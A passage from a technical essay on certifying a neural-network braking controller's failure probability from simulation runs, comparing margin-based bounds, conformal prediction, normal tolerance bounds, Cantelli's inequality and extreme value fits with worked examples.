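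This is good evidence that the method is practical, but the guarantee covers only a single step. If the model updates ten times a second, a 10-second braking run has 100 steps, and the chance of at least one larger discrepancy could be as high as 100ε. The disturbances are also independent and uniform, so they tend to cancel out over a run, whereas a real error, such as overestimating the grip of the road, pushes the same way at every step.

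Vincent and colleagues instead treat simulator error as a shift in probabilities, and adapt their bounds to tolerate a chosen amount of it. If no event's probability differs by more than τ between simulator and reality, the real failure probability is at most ε + τ. This needs no margins, but for a target of 10⁻⁴ the simulator must match every event's real probability to within about 10⁻⁴. With a margin buffer, every simulated run can have some error, as long as the buffer is large enough to cover it.

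### The average of the worst margins

The smallest-margin bound limits how often a margin falls below m, but not how far below. Two controllers might fail equally often, one by stopping 1.9 metres from the leading car and the other by hitting it. To account for the severity of failures, researchers use conditional value-at-risk, which averages −ρ over the worst fraction α of runs. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such measures, also describes entropic value-at-risk, which is more conservative.

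At any level α, value-at-risk is at most conditional value-at-risk, which is at most entropic value-at-risk. If any of the three is zero or less, the failure probability is at most α. An engineer can therefore certify p ≤ 10⁻⁴ by showing that conditional value-at-risk at level 10⁻⁴ is at most zero. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a controller can meet the target even when the average over its worst runs is above zero.

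Bounding the average also requires knowing the worst possible margin. The bound in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) starts from the smallest sampled margin, m, and assumes that every margin below m takes the worst possible value. For the braking controller, that value is −2 metres, because the gap cannot be less than zero.

Suppose again that m = 0.8 after 29,956 runs. With 95% confidence, at most one run in 10,000 has a margin below 0.8, and at worst all such runs have margins of −2. The average over all runs is at least 0.9999 × 0.8 − 0.0001 × 2, or about 0.7997 metres. Among the worst 0.1% of runs, up to a tenth could have margins of −2, so their average is at least 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.52. Among the worst 0.01% of runs, all could have margins of −2, so the bound is −2, which the engineer knew before testing. Raising this bound to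 zero would take about 105,000 runs, even if the smallest margin stayed at 0.8.

If the worst possible margin is unknown, no number of runs is enough to bound the mean margin. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents a result, dating back to Bahadur and Savage (1956), that a confidence interval for the mean must have infinite expected length if it is valid for every distribution with a finite mean. This is because a very rare run with an enormous negative margin can move the mean arbitrarily far, while almost no sample would contain it. Cleaveland and colleagues note that clipping extreme values avoids this problem, but the bound then applies to the mean of the clipped margins. Value-at-risk doesn't have this problem because it depends on how much probability lies below a level, not on how far below it lies.

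### Conformal prediction

One well-known guarantee seems to need only a third as many runs. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for attaching error rates to predictions. Suppose an engineer does n runs and then one more. If the runs are independent, or at least exchangeable (meaning that their order carries no information), each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the worst. So

P(next ρ < smallest of the first n) ≤ 1/(n + 1).

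For 10⁻⁴ this takes 9,999 runs instead of 29,956.

The formula is right, but its probability is an average over all the batches the engineer might have drawn. Some batches contain an unusually bad run, so a new run is very unlikely to have a smaller margin. Others miss the bad part of the distribution, and the chance of a worse run is then above 10⁻⁴. When margins have a continuous distribution, this happens in about 37% of batches of 9,999 runs. The engineer has one batch, and can be only 63% confident that the chance of a worse run is at most 10⁻⁴. At 95% confidence, 9,999 runs support a bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁴, the same bound that the zero-failure test gives.

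A controller with p = 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target, would complete 9,999 runs without a failure about 13.5% of the time, so the conformal formula does not provide a certification test with a 5% error rate.

Averaging over batches makes more sense for a monitor that issues many predictions. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) predict a car's STL margin over the next few moments and raise an alarm if it may become negative. Standard conformal prediction requires road conditions to be exchangeable with those in the calibration data. They use an adaptive version that drops this requirement and widens or narrows its predictions after every step, depending on whether the last one was wrong.

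The adaptive version guarantees only that the long-run fraction of wrong predictions approaches the chosen rate. The bound on the difference between the two shrinks at a speed that depends on the size of the adjustments. With a typical setting of 0.01, the bound takes about a million steps to fall below 10⁻⁴. The errors could still cluster when the car is in danger.

### Why no procedure needs far fewer runs

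All of these bounds need at least as many runs as pass-or-fail counting for the same failure-probability claim. Without further assumptions, no other use of the margins can do better than counting, and the proof is short.

Suppose a procedure uses the margins and anything else in the recordings of n runs to decide whether to certify a system. Its probability of certifying a system with p > ε must be at most δ, whatever the distribution of runs. Let P be the distribution of runs from a safe controller, perhaps one that never fails and always has wide margins. Adding a random fault to this controller makes it unsafe. Before each run, a hidden coin flip triggers the fault with probability w, slightly more than ε. If the fault is triggered, the run fails. Otherwise, the run is drawn from P.

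With probability (1 − w)^n the fault never occurs in n runs. The recordings are then exactly what n runs from the safe controller would be, margins included. If the procedure certifies the safe controller with probability 1 − β, it must therefore certify the unsafe one with probability at least (1 − w)^n (1 − β). This may not exceed δ. Letting w fall towards ε and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln((1 − β)/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

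For ε = 10⁻⁴, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the bound is 28,903 runs, only 3.5% fewer than the zero-failure test. This reduction doesn't depend on margins, since an engineer can get it by doing 28,903 runs and, if all of them pass, withholding the certificate at random one time in ten. A procedure that rejects a perfect controller half the time still needs 23,025 runs. If the procedure must always certify a perfect controller, β is zero and the bound equals the number of runs in the zero-failure test.

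Stopping early when the margins look good doesn't help either. A similar calculation gives the same lower bound on the average number of runs before a certificate is issued.

The unsafe controller in this proof is realistic, since the braking network that occasionally fails to detect the leading car is the same kind of mixture. The proof also implies that no procedure can rule out such faults with substantially fewer runs than counting would take.

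Statisticians have used the argument for decades. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) describes how Bahadur and Savage applied it to the mean, using total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For every possible value of the mean, some distribution with that mean is arbitrarily close to the original in total variation, so no sample size can reliably separate the two and the problem is impossible. A failure probability is easier to handle, because the mixture must change the probability of failure by more than ε to turn a controller that never fails into one with p > ε. The two distributions therefore cannot be arbitrarily close, and a sample can distinguish them, although it must be large.

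Vincent and colleagues cite a result that no method without random choices improves on the exact binomial bound when the data are only passes and failures. The mixture argument shows why also recording margins doesn't allow a better bound when every run passes.

### The premises behind the limit

The proof assumes that the runs are independent, that they all come from one fixed distribution, and that the procedure must work whatever that distribution is. Methods that need fewer runs have to drop at least one of these conditions.

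| Premise | Methods that give it up | What they do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Runs are independent | Multilevel splitting | Copy the runs that come closest to failure and restart them part-way through |
| Runs come from one fixed distribution | Importance sampling, and tests in which the engineer chooses the inputs | Try dangerous conditions more often than they would occur in use |
| The distribution could be anything | Bounds that assume a normal shape or a known variance | Rule out distributions of the wrong shape or spread |
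| The distribution could be anything | Tail models | Assume that the smallest margins follow a formula that continues past zero |
| The distribution could be anything | Bounds from a Lipschitz constant | Rule out sudden drops in the margin between similar conditions |

An engineer with a suitable simulator can control whether runs are independent and come from a fixed distribution, by deciding where each run starts and correcting for the choice afterwards. But dropping the premise that the margins could have any distribution requires knowledge about the controller, which the test runs can't fully supply. For example, a check that the margins of 1,000 runs look normal would probably miss a fault that occurs in one run out of 10,000.

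## Bounds from the mean, the variance or an assumed normal shape

For decades, factory inspectors have had to choose between counting failures and using measurements. Suppose a customer receives 5,000 bags of a granulated product, and no particle may be smaller than a set size. An inspector can sort a sample of bags into good and bad (inspection by attributes) or measure the smallest particle in each sampled bag and use those measurements (inspection by variables).

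*Variables Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter that uses this example, compares sample sizes for a plan that should accept 95% of lots with 1% bad bags and only 10% of lots with 4.6%. Counting bad bags takes a sample of 172, while measuring takes 63, or 21 if the standard deviation is already known, provided that the measurements follow a normal distribution. The US Department of Defense issued a standard for measurement-based plans in 1957, based on work by Lieberman and Resnikoff (1955), and the current American and international standards descend from it. *The effect of nonnormality on variables sampling plans* (Montgomery, 1985) notes that measuring is often much more efficient when the acceptable failure fraction is very small, as it is in a safety claim.

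### The normal tolerance bound

To apply the method to a controller, treat each run as an item, its margin as the measurement and zero as the specification limit. If the margins are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the failure probability is

p = Φ(−μ/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For p to be at most 10⁻⁴, the mean must be at least 3.72 standard deviations above zero.

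The engineer has only the sample mean x̄ and sample standard deviation s from n runs, and certifies the controller if x̄ ≥ ks. The factor k is somewhat larger than 3.72 to allow for samples that make the controller look safer than it is, and is set using a controller exactly at the limit, with μ/σ = 3.72. For that controller, √n·x̄/s follows a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality parameter 3.72√n. The value that this distribution exceeds with probability δ, divided by √n, is k. Controllers with a smaller μ/σ pass less often, so the error rate is at most δ for every unsafe controller with normal margins. *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package* (Young, 2016) gives the formula for k and software that computes it.

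For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, k is about 4.24. If 100 runs of the braking controller have a mean margin of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre, the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 5 and the controller passes. If the standard deviation is 1.2 metres, the ratio is 4.17 and the controller does not pass. k rises to about 5.2 for 20 runs and falls to 3.87 for 1,000.

If the margins are exactly normal, this is a finite-sample bound, so 100 runs can replace 29,956. That comparison slightly overstates the reduction, because the 100-run test rejects good controllers more often. A controller with p = 10⁻⁵ passes the zero-failure test about 74% of the time, but the 100-run test only a little more than half the time. Matching the 74% takes about 170 runs, or 18 if the engineer knows σ, which is still a reduction of more than 99%. The mixture argument doesn't apply here, because a controller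 with normal margins and an occasional fault no longer has normal margins.

### The same mean and spread with a heavier tail

Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom is symmetric and bell-shaped like the normal, but extreme values are more common. Suppose a controller's margins have this shape, with a mean 4.24 standard deviations above zero. Its failure probability is then about 1.9 × 10⁻³, or 19 times the target. The controller would still pass the 100-run test more than half the time, although the test's error rate is supposed to be 5%.

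The engineer might hope to notice the difference in the data. This is how many of 100 runs, on average, would fall below various points:

| Standard deviations below the mean | Normal | Student t, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| 4.24 | 0.001 | 0.19 |

Failures begin 4.24 standard deviations below the mean. The Student distribution produces about 170 times as many of them as the normal, but most batches of 100 runs still contain none. The two distributions are almost identical two standard deviations below the mean, where a batch usually has a couple of runs.

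A formal test of normality uses all the margins, so it would sometimes detect that this distribution is not normal, from its narrower centre or from an extreme run. It would be much less likely to detect a distribution that follows the normal curve for three standard deviations and departs from it only after that. Passing the test means that the sample did not contain enough evidence against normality, and a sample of 100 contains almost no evidence about events with a probability of 10⁻⁴.

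One of Young's examples shows a more reasonable use of such a test. A machine fills containers with a litre of milk, and 20 sampled containers pass the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for normality, with a p-value of 0.62. The normal formula then gives 95% confidence that at least 90% of containers hold more than 0.961 litres. This claim is about the lowest tenth of containers, and a sample of 20 usually includes a couple of them. The normal assumption also makes little difference here. The smallest-margin bound, which assumes nothing about the shape, gives 88% confidence that at least 90% of containers hold at least 0.968 litres, the lowest fill in the sample. Assuming a normal shape saves many samples only when the claim goes far beyond the data, where the engineer can't check the shape.

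A rare fault is even harder to detect than a heavy tail. Suppose the braking controller's margins are normal with a mean of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre, except that the missed detection occurs in one run out of 5,000 and gives a margin of −2 metres. The fault lowers the mean by 1.4 millimetres and raises the standard deviation by about 5 millimetres. The 100-run test would certify this unsafe controller about 97% of the time.

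### Why margins have no general reason to be normal

The usual justification for a normal distribution is the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small, independent contributions is approximately normal. The braking margin, however, is a minimum, and taking a minimum tends to stretch the lower tail.

Suppose the gap at each of 100 moments were exactly normal and independent of the others. If the mean of the resulting margin were 4.24 of its own standard deviations above zero, the controller would fail with a probability of about 7.6 × 10⁻⁴, more than seven times the target. In a real run the gaps at neighbouring moments are closely related, which would bring the minimum nearer to normal in this example. How much nearer depends on the controller. (Extreme value theory starts from the behaviour of minima, and fits a formula only to the smallest margins.)

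The physics also distorts the distribution of the gap. A car's stopping distance is roughly its speed squared, divided by twice the grip of the road times the acceleration of gravity. At 30 metres per second, a grip of 0.7 gives about 66 metres. Raising the grip to 1.0 shortens this by 20 metres, while lowering it to 0.4 lengthens it by 49. So even if grip varied symmetrically, its effect on the gap would be lopsided, with the longer tail on the dangerous side. The neural network's response is also nonlinear, and it may brake quite differently in two situations that look similar.

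The controller is also meant to prevent small gaps, which changes the part of the distribution that matters most. The current ISO standard, *Sampling procedures for inspection by variables* (2022), warns that its procedures are unsuitable for lots already screened for bad items. Screening removes part of the tail, so the remaining measurements are no longer normal. A backup system that brakes fully whenever the gap falls to 3 metres would have a similar effect. Many runs that would otherwise have had low margins would end up with margins just under 1 metre, and p would depend mainly on how often the backup braked too late. The mean and standard deviation of ordinary runs contain very little information about how often that happens.

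### Bounds from the mean and variance alone

An engineer who gives up normality can still use the mean and variance, because they limit how much probability can lie far from the mean. The one-sided version of this limit is Cantelli's inequality, which *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022) traces to a formula that Cantelli published in 1928. If the true mean margin is k standard deviations above zero, then

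p ≤ 1/(1 + k²).

The proof adds a constant u ≥ 0 to μ − ρ. A failing run has μ − ρ + u greater than kσ + u. The average of (μ − ρ + u)² over all runs is σ² + u², so the fraction of failing runs can't exceed (σ² + u²)/(kσ + u)². Choosing u = σ/k minimizes this bound and gives the inequality.

At k = 4.24 the bound is about 5.3%. This is weaker than the bound from counting passes, since 100 passes out of 100 show with 95% confidence that p is at most 3%. Cantelli's bound also assumes that the engineer knows the mean and variance exactly, which no sample can provide. A bound of 10⁻⁴ requires k to be about 100, so with a mean margin of 5 metres, the standard deviation would have to be about 5 centimetres across all the speeds, road surfaces and leading cars in the test.

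*Between Chebyshev and Cantelli* (Pinelis, 2010) points out that a distribution with only two possible values attains the bound, so no formula can improve on it without more information. In the braking example, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, such a controller would have a margin of almost exactly zero in 5.3% of runs and about 4.48 metres in the rest. If the low value is just below zero, all the runs in that 5.3% fail. This controller is contrived, and 100 runs would almost certainly reveal it, but the mean and variance alone can't rule it out.

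Assuming that the distribution has a single peak multiplies the bound by 4/9, which helps less than one might expect:

| What the engineer assumes about the margins | Largest p when the mean is 4.24 standard deviations above zero | Standard deviations needed for p ≤ 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 |
| Minimum of 100 independent normal values | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 |
| Student t with 4 degrees of freedom | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 9.2 |
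| Any shape with a single peak | 2.3% | 67 |
| Any shape with a finite variance | 5.3% | 100 |

All five rows use the true mean and standard deviation, so none of the differences between them come from sampling error. *Acceptance Sampling* (Malik, 1985) describes saving samples and being robust to prior assumptions as conflicting aims, and the table suggests how severe the conflict is at 10⁻⁴.

Putting estimates of the mean and variance into Chebyshev's inequality can give unreliable results, as Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015) warn in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*. They build on a corrected inequality from 1984 that needs only independent runs from one distribution. It bounds the probability that the next run's value lies at least λ sample standard deviations above or below the sample mean. For 100 runs and λ = 4.24, the bound is 6/101, or about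 5.9%.

For n runs, the corrected bound is at least 1/(n + 1), however large λ is. Reaching 10⁻⁴ therefore takes at least 9,999 runs, and with exactly that many, the sample mean must be about 100 sample standard deviations above zero. Like the basic conformal guarantee, the bound holds on average over batches and is not a confidence statement about p.

A confidence statement requires a limit on how far the sample variance can fall below the true variance. *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2012) derives this limit from a cap on the kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values contribute to the spread. But an engineer who doesn't know the distribution's tail won't know its kurtosis. The kurtosis of the Student distribution with 4 degrees of freedom is infinite, so any finite cap would be wrong for it.

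### When long records support a shape

Defenders of inspection by variables can fairly reply that the standards restrict its use. The American standard, *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Variables for Percent Nonconforming* (American Society for Quality, 2003), applies "only when the normality of the measurements is assured" and warns against using the plans just because measurements are available. ISO requires a process under statistical control, meaning that its variation is stable over time, and measurements that are normally distributed or nearly so.

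Some factories can meet these conditions. A filling machine may run for years with the same settings, and its records can show the shape of the distribution in far more detail than one sample could. If later lots differ only in their mean and spread, the factory needs to learn the shape only once, and a small sample from each new lot is enough to estimate the mean and spread. The method can validly save so many measurements because the old records supply the information that the small sample lacks.

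But the records have to include runs as rare as the failures in the claim. Under a normal distribution, about ten of 100,000 runs would fall more than 3.72 standard deviations below the mean, which is barely enough for a rough check of the shape there. If those runs came from the same controller under the same conditions, the engineer could simply count the failures, because 100,000 runs is more than three times as many as the zero-failure test needs.

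The records save runs only if they come from something else whose margins have the same distribution shape, such as an earlier version of the controller. That assumption is hard to defend for a neural network, because retraining can change how it behaves in rare situations while barely changing its average margin. A safety claim about one new controller also resembles an isolated lot more than a long series from a steady process. ISO (2023) has a separate standard for isolated lots, but it still assumes a normal or near-normal measurement.

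The defence is stronger for individual components. The maker of a distance sensor may have millions of measurements of its error under fixed conditions, and retraining the braking network doesn't change the sensor. An engineer can use that error distribution as an input to the simulator, but the shape of the resulting margin distribution will depend on the controller and the road.

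## Extrapolating to failure with extreme value theory

An engineer can use extreme value theory to fit a distribution to a controller's worst margins alone, rather than a normal curve to all of them. Hydrologists were among the first to use the theory, to estimate flood risk, and insurers use it to price very large losses. In *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Åsljung (2022) used it to estimate from near-collisions how often collisions would occur.

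### Peaks over threshold

The most common version of the method is peaks over threshold. For the braking controller it has four steps.

1. Choose a small margin u, for example 1 metre.
2. Of the n runs, keep the k with margins below u, and record each one's shortfall, y = u − ρ. A run fails if its shortfall is greater than u.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the k shortfalls. Under this distribution, a shortfall exceeds y with probability (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).
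4. Multiply the fraction of runs below u by the fitted probability that a shortfall exceeds u:

p ≈ (k/n)(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ, in metres, sets the typical size of a shortfall. The shape ξ controls how quickly large shortfalls become rare. If ξ is positive, their probability falls slowly, like a power of y. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and the probability falls exponentially. If ξ is negative, no shortfall can exceed σ/|ξ|. The estimate of p is then zero if that limit is u or less.

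Engineers usually choose σ and ξ by maximum likelihood. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use a method that is easier to do by hand and needs only the mean ȳ and variance s² of the shortfalls:

ξ = ½(1 − ȳ²/s²), σ = ½ȳ(1 + ȳ²/s²).

This distribution is used because of a theorem that Balkema and de Haan published in 1974 and Pickands in 1975. As u falls towards the lowest margin the system can produce, the distribution of shortfalls below u gets arbitrarily close to a generalized Pareto distribution, with a fixed ξ and a σ that depends on u. The theorem requires that the smallest margin in a batch, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a limiting distribution as the batch grows. Most continuous distributions in textbooks meet this condition, including the normal (ξ = 0), the uniform (ξ = −1) and Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom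 (ξ = ¼). Some discrete distributions, such as the geometric, do not.

The theorem holds in the limit as the threshold approaches the lowest possible margin. If a controller can fail, that margin is below zero, so the limit lies inside the failure region, while the engineer's threshold is above it. Lam and Mottet (2015) also point out in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* that there is no general result on how extreme the threshold must be before the approximation is good. In addition, "close" here refers to the absolute difference between two probabilities. If 2% of runs fall below u, a difference of half a percentage point between the true and fitted curves would be hard to see on a plot, but it would change p by 10⁻⁴, which is as large as the target itself.

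### A worked fit

Suppose that 10,000 runs of the braking controller all pass, 200 of them have margins below 1 metre, and the average shortfall of those 200 is 0.2 metres. The estimate of p depends heavily on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Estimate of p with σ = 0.2 m | σ that keeps the average shortfall at 0.2 m | Estimate of p with that σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.18 m | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.20 m | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
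| −0.1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.22 m | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.24 m | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

With 200 shortfalls, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07. A fitted value of 0 therefore has a 95% interval from about −0.14 to 0.14, which contains the ξ values in the first three rows. The interval for a fitted value of −0.1 contains those in the last three.

Holding σ at 0.2 metres exaggerates the differences between the estimates of p. Errors in the estimates of σ and ξ tend to go in opposite directions, with a correlation of about −0.7, because the data determine the average shortfall fairly well. The last column allows for this, and its highest estimate of p is still more than 90 times its lowest. Its rows differ in how much the shortfalls vary. Reducing their standard deviation from 20.0 to 18.3 centimetres changes ξ from 0 to −0.1 and makes the estimate of p almost three times lower.

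If the fit gives ξ = 0, an approximate 95% upper limit for p is between 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 4 × 10⁻⁴, depending on how the engineer calculates it. Counting the same 10,000 passes gives an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴ without any assumption about the tail. Here the fit adds a best guess for p but doesn't improve the limit.

Extrapolation saves more runs when the controller is safer. If the average shortfall were 0.1 metres, again with ξ = 0, the estimate would be 9 × 10⁻⁷. Its approximate upper limit would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ if the engineer treats the error in ln p as normal, and about 2 × 10⁻⁵ if the engineer takes the highest p among all the parameter pairs that fit the data almost as well as the best one. Counting would take roughly 3 to 15 times as many runs to reach these limits. Both ways of calculating the limit are standard and correct for very large samples, so their fivefold disagreement suggests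 that 200 shortfalls are too few to rely on either.

### The case for fitting only the tail

The best argument for the method is that it assumes much less than a normal fit does. Suppose an engineer knew the exact mean and variance of the shortfalls in the worst 2% of runs, and used them to estimate a failure probability that is really 10⁻⁴. The estimate would be 0.92 × 10⁻⁴ if the margins were normal and 1.02 × 10⁻⁴ if they followed Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom. In the Student's t case, fitting a normal curve to all the margins would give about 10⁻²⁰. The same two-parameter formula works for both tails, so the engineer doesn't have to know in advance which one applies.

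The method also fits only the runs closest to failure, which are the most relevant. A run that cleared the 2-metre line by 30 centimetres probably has more in common with a failure than one that cleared it by 6 metres. Odd network behaviour on easy runs can't distort the fit, because those runs are left out.

The engineer can also check the fit by repeating it at several thresholds. If the shortfalls below 1 metre follow a generalized Pareto distribution, those below 0.5 metres must follow one with the same ξ, so ξ and the estimate of p should stay stable as the threshold changes. Another check is to compare the number of runs that fall below 0.5 metres with the number the first fit predicts.

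Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, ran a large check of this kind. They trained a network to price financial options and measured its error on 100 test sets of 100,000 contracts each. They used the 270 largest errors in a test set to estimate how often the network would make errors of various sizes, then compared the estimates with the frequencies in all 10 million contracts. On average, the estimates were accurate for error frequencies from 0.25% down to 0.01%. For rarer errors, they became unreliable because the largest possible error was hard to estimate.

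This is a success, but a test set of 100,000 still contains about ten errors beyond the 0.01% level. The estimates were accurate where some data remained, but became inaccurate when extrapolated beyond the data.

Checks at intermediate thresholds have the same limitation. In the worked fit, the four pairs of ξ and σ that keep the average shortfall at 0.2 metres predict about 17, 16, 15 and 14 runs below 0.5 metres. The observed number would vary by about 4 either way by chance, so this check can't distinguish between fits whose estimates of p differ by a factor of more than 90. It could reveal a badly wrong fit, but it gives almost no information about the shape of the tail between the smallest observed margin and zero.

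### Errors outside the confidence interval

The usual confidence interval for p accounts for sampling error in k/n, σ and ξ. This asymptotic interval requires both a large k and a threshold u low enough for the generalized Pareto distribution to be accurate. These requirements conflict, because lowering u leaves fewer runs. Lowering u until only 50 runs remain doubles the standard error of ξ to about 0.14. Raising u until 2,000 remain cuts the standard error to about 0.02, but then the "tail" contains a fifth of all runs, many of which are ordinary.

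Engineers often choose u by looking at plots, and the interval treats their choice as if they had made it before seeing the data. *COR* studies in road safety estimate crash risk from near misses, and one of them, *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025), avoids peaks over threshold partly because its results are so sensitive to the threshold. (Another reason is that near misses in continuous traffic data come in clusters. Taking one margin from each independent run avoids that problem.)

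Pérez Mendoza and Godin automate the choice of threshold with a series of goodness-of-fit tests, and use a plain empirical estimate if no threshold passes. They caution that a pass doesn't show that the tail is generalized Pareto, and that a very low threshold may pass only because little data remains for the test.

The interval also does not account for the choice of measurement scale, which can change the estimate, as the relabelling argument shows. It assumes that the shortfalls are continuous, but if the simulator records the gap to the nearest 10 centimetres, the 200 shortfalls in the worked fit take only about ten different values. Rounding to the nearest millimetre would be harmless, but a yes-or-no predicate that gives many runs the same margin would leave no smooth tail to extend.

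Extrapolation is least reliable when failures have more than one cause. If the safer controller, with its average shortfall of 0.1 metres, also had the missed detection in one run out of 5,000, p would rise to just over 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the fault doesn't occur in the 10,000 runs, the engineer sees the same 200 shortfalls as before and gets an estimate near 9 × 10⁻⁷. An engineer who used the lower of the two upper limits would certify this unsafe controller about one time in eight, although the stated error rate is one in twenty.

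The theorem can still hold for this controller. But its lowest possible margins all come from missed detections, so the limiting shape is set by the margins in those runs and appears only at thresholds below zero. The near misses have a different cause, such as late braking on wet roads, so the shape of their distribution gives no information about the fault.

Finally, a fit with negative ξ can make failure look impossible when it isn't. Suppose the true tail has ξ = −0.1 and σ = 0.22 metres, as in the third row of the table, so that p is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. With 50 shortfalls instead of 200, roughly one fit in nine would put the lowest possible margin above zero and so estimate p as exactly zero. An interval calculated around that estimate may be meaningless, because small changes in ξ and σ leave the estimate at zero.

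Physical limits don't remove this danger. An engineer can know that the braking margin can't go below −2 metres without knowing whether the controller ever gets there. Junike and Oesting faced a similar situation. Their network's errors had to be bounded, but standard estimates of ξ often came out positive, so they derived an estimator that is always negative. It suits their problem, but for margins it would produce a finite lowest margin from any dataset, including one from a controller that fails.

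### Worst-case tails

Because the fitted tail may be wrong, some statisticians look for the worst tail consistent with a weaker assumption. Lam and Mottet assume only that the density is convex beyond some point, so it falls more and more slowly and has no bumps. Common distributions such as the normal, lognormal and Pareto all have tails like this.

Their method needs the probability β beyond the starting point, and the density's height η and steepness ν at that point. They prove that the worst-case tail is always made of a few straight lines, which a computer can find quickly. They replace the three numbers with confidence intervals from the data. If those intervals are jointly valid and the tail is convex, the final bound has the stated confidence.

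They compared it with the usual method on samples of 200 from a lognormal distribution, repeating the experiment 100 times:

| Range | True probability | Nominal 95% generalized Pareto intervals that reached the truth | Worst-case bounds that reached the truth | Average worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 62% | 94% | 1.0 × 10⁻² |
| 6 to 7 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 51% | 100% | 4.3 × 10⁻³ |
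| 9 to 10 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 37% | 100% | 2.3 × 10⁻³ |

This is strong evidence against trusting the usual intervals in small samples, although the test is harsh because a typical sample has only about 24 values above the threshold. The worst-case bounds almost always held, but the average bound in the last row is about 660 times the true value. Lam and Mottet recommend the usual fit for estimating an order of magnitude and their own method when a bound is needed.

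The bound from convexity is too loose for a safety claim. In the worked fit with ξ = 0, the three numbers at a margin of 1 metre are β = 0.02, η = 0.1 and ν = 0.5. A convex density can't fall below the straight line that starts at height η and falls with slope ν, so at least η²/(2ν) = 0.01 of the probability lies close to the threshold. The other 0.01 can form a long, thin tail, almost all of it beyond the failure line. The worst-case p is therefore 1%, even if the engineer knows all three numbers exactly. Requiring the gap to be non-negative lowers this only to about 0.5%, while counting failures in the same runs gives 0.03%.

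The convexity assumption also excludes the most important fault. If missed detections produce a cluster of margins near −2 metres, the density has a bump there, so it is not convex.

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, start from a fitted extreme value distribution and consider every distribution within a distance δ of it. They measure distance by Rényi divergence, which depends on the ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions assign to each outcome. The divergence has an adjustable degree α, and values close to 1 allow much heavier tails than the fitted distribution has. At α = 1, the worst-case distribution can have a tail so heavy that its mean is infinite. They suggest choosing α to match the uncertainty in the fitted shape and estimating δ from the data.

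One of their examples uses 48 years of rainfall records from south-west England. The fitted estimate of the daily rainfall level exceeded about once a century was 98.6 mm, give or take 17.7 mm, and the worst-case estimate with α = 2 and δ = 0.05 was about 132 mm. In another example, they drew 2,000 values from a distribution with a large gap, so every value was either below 5 or above 55. Most of the standard 95% intervals for the level exceeded once in 1,000 draws fell far below the true level, while the worst-case estimates were all above it. That is encouraging for systems with more than one failure cause, but about 17% of the values, or hundreds of them, were above the gap, whereas the sample may contain no cases of the braking fault.

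With the same α and δ around the fitted tail of the worked example, the estimate of p rises from 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ to about 5 × 10⁻⁴, again above the bound from counting.

The method does not protect against a fit that wrongly rules out failure. Blanchet and Murthy show that if the fitted distribution has a finite endpoint, no distribution within the chosen distance of it puts any probability beyond that endpoint. If the fit puts the lowest possible margin at 10 centimetres, the fitted and worst-case failure probabilities are both zero.

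### Uses with STL margins

Few, if any, papers published in 2025 and 2026 seem to fit generalized Pareto distributions to STL margins themselves. The closest is probably *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026), which studies requirements that compare several runs of a system, such as limits on how much a program's output reveals about a password. Its logic can refer to the smallest value of a numerical score over all possible runs. Ahmadian and Torfah estimate this minimum by fitting a distribution to the lowest scores and taking its endpoint. They keep sampling until the approximate error of that endpoint is small enough. In a test on simulated password systems, the estimates came within 0.02 of the true values.

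Ahmadian and Torfah state a guarantee with a fixed tolerance and error rate. Its proof assumes that the fitted parameters are approximately normal in large samples and that the scores follow the limiting distribution, so it counts here as an asymptotic interval. For the braking controller, their method would estimate the minimum margin. Showing that this minimum is positive means showing that no run can ever fail, which is harder than estimating a failure probability, and any fit with ξ ≥ 0 gives a minimum of minus infinity. They note that the method does not work for yes-or-no values, so they use a sequential test for those.

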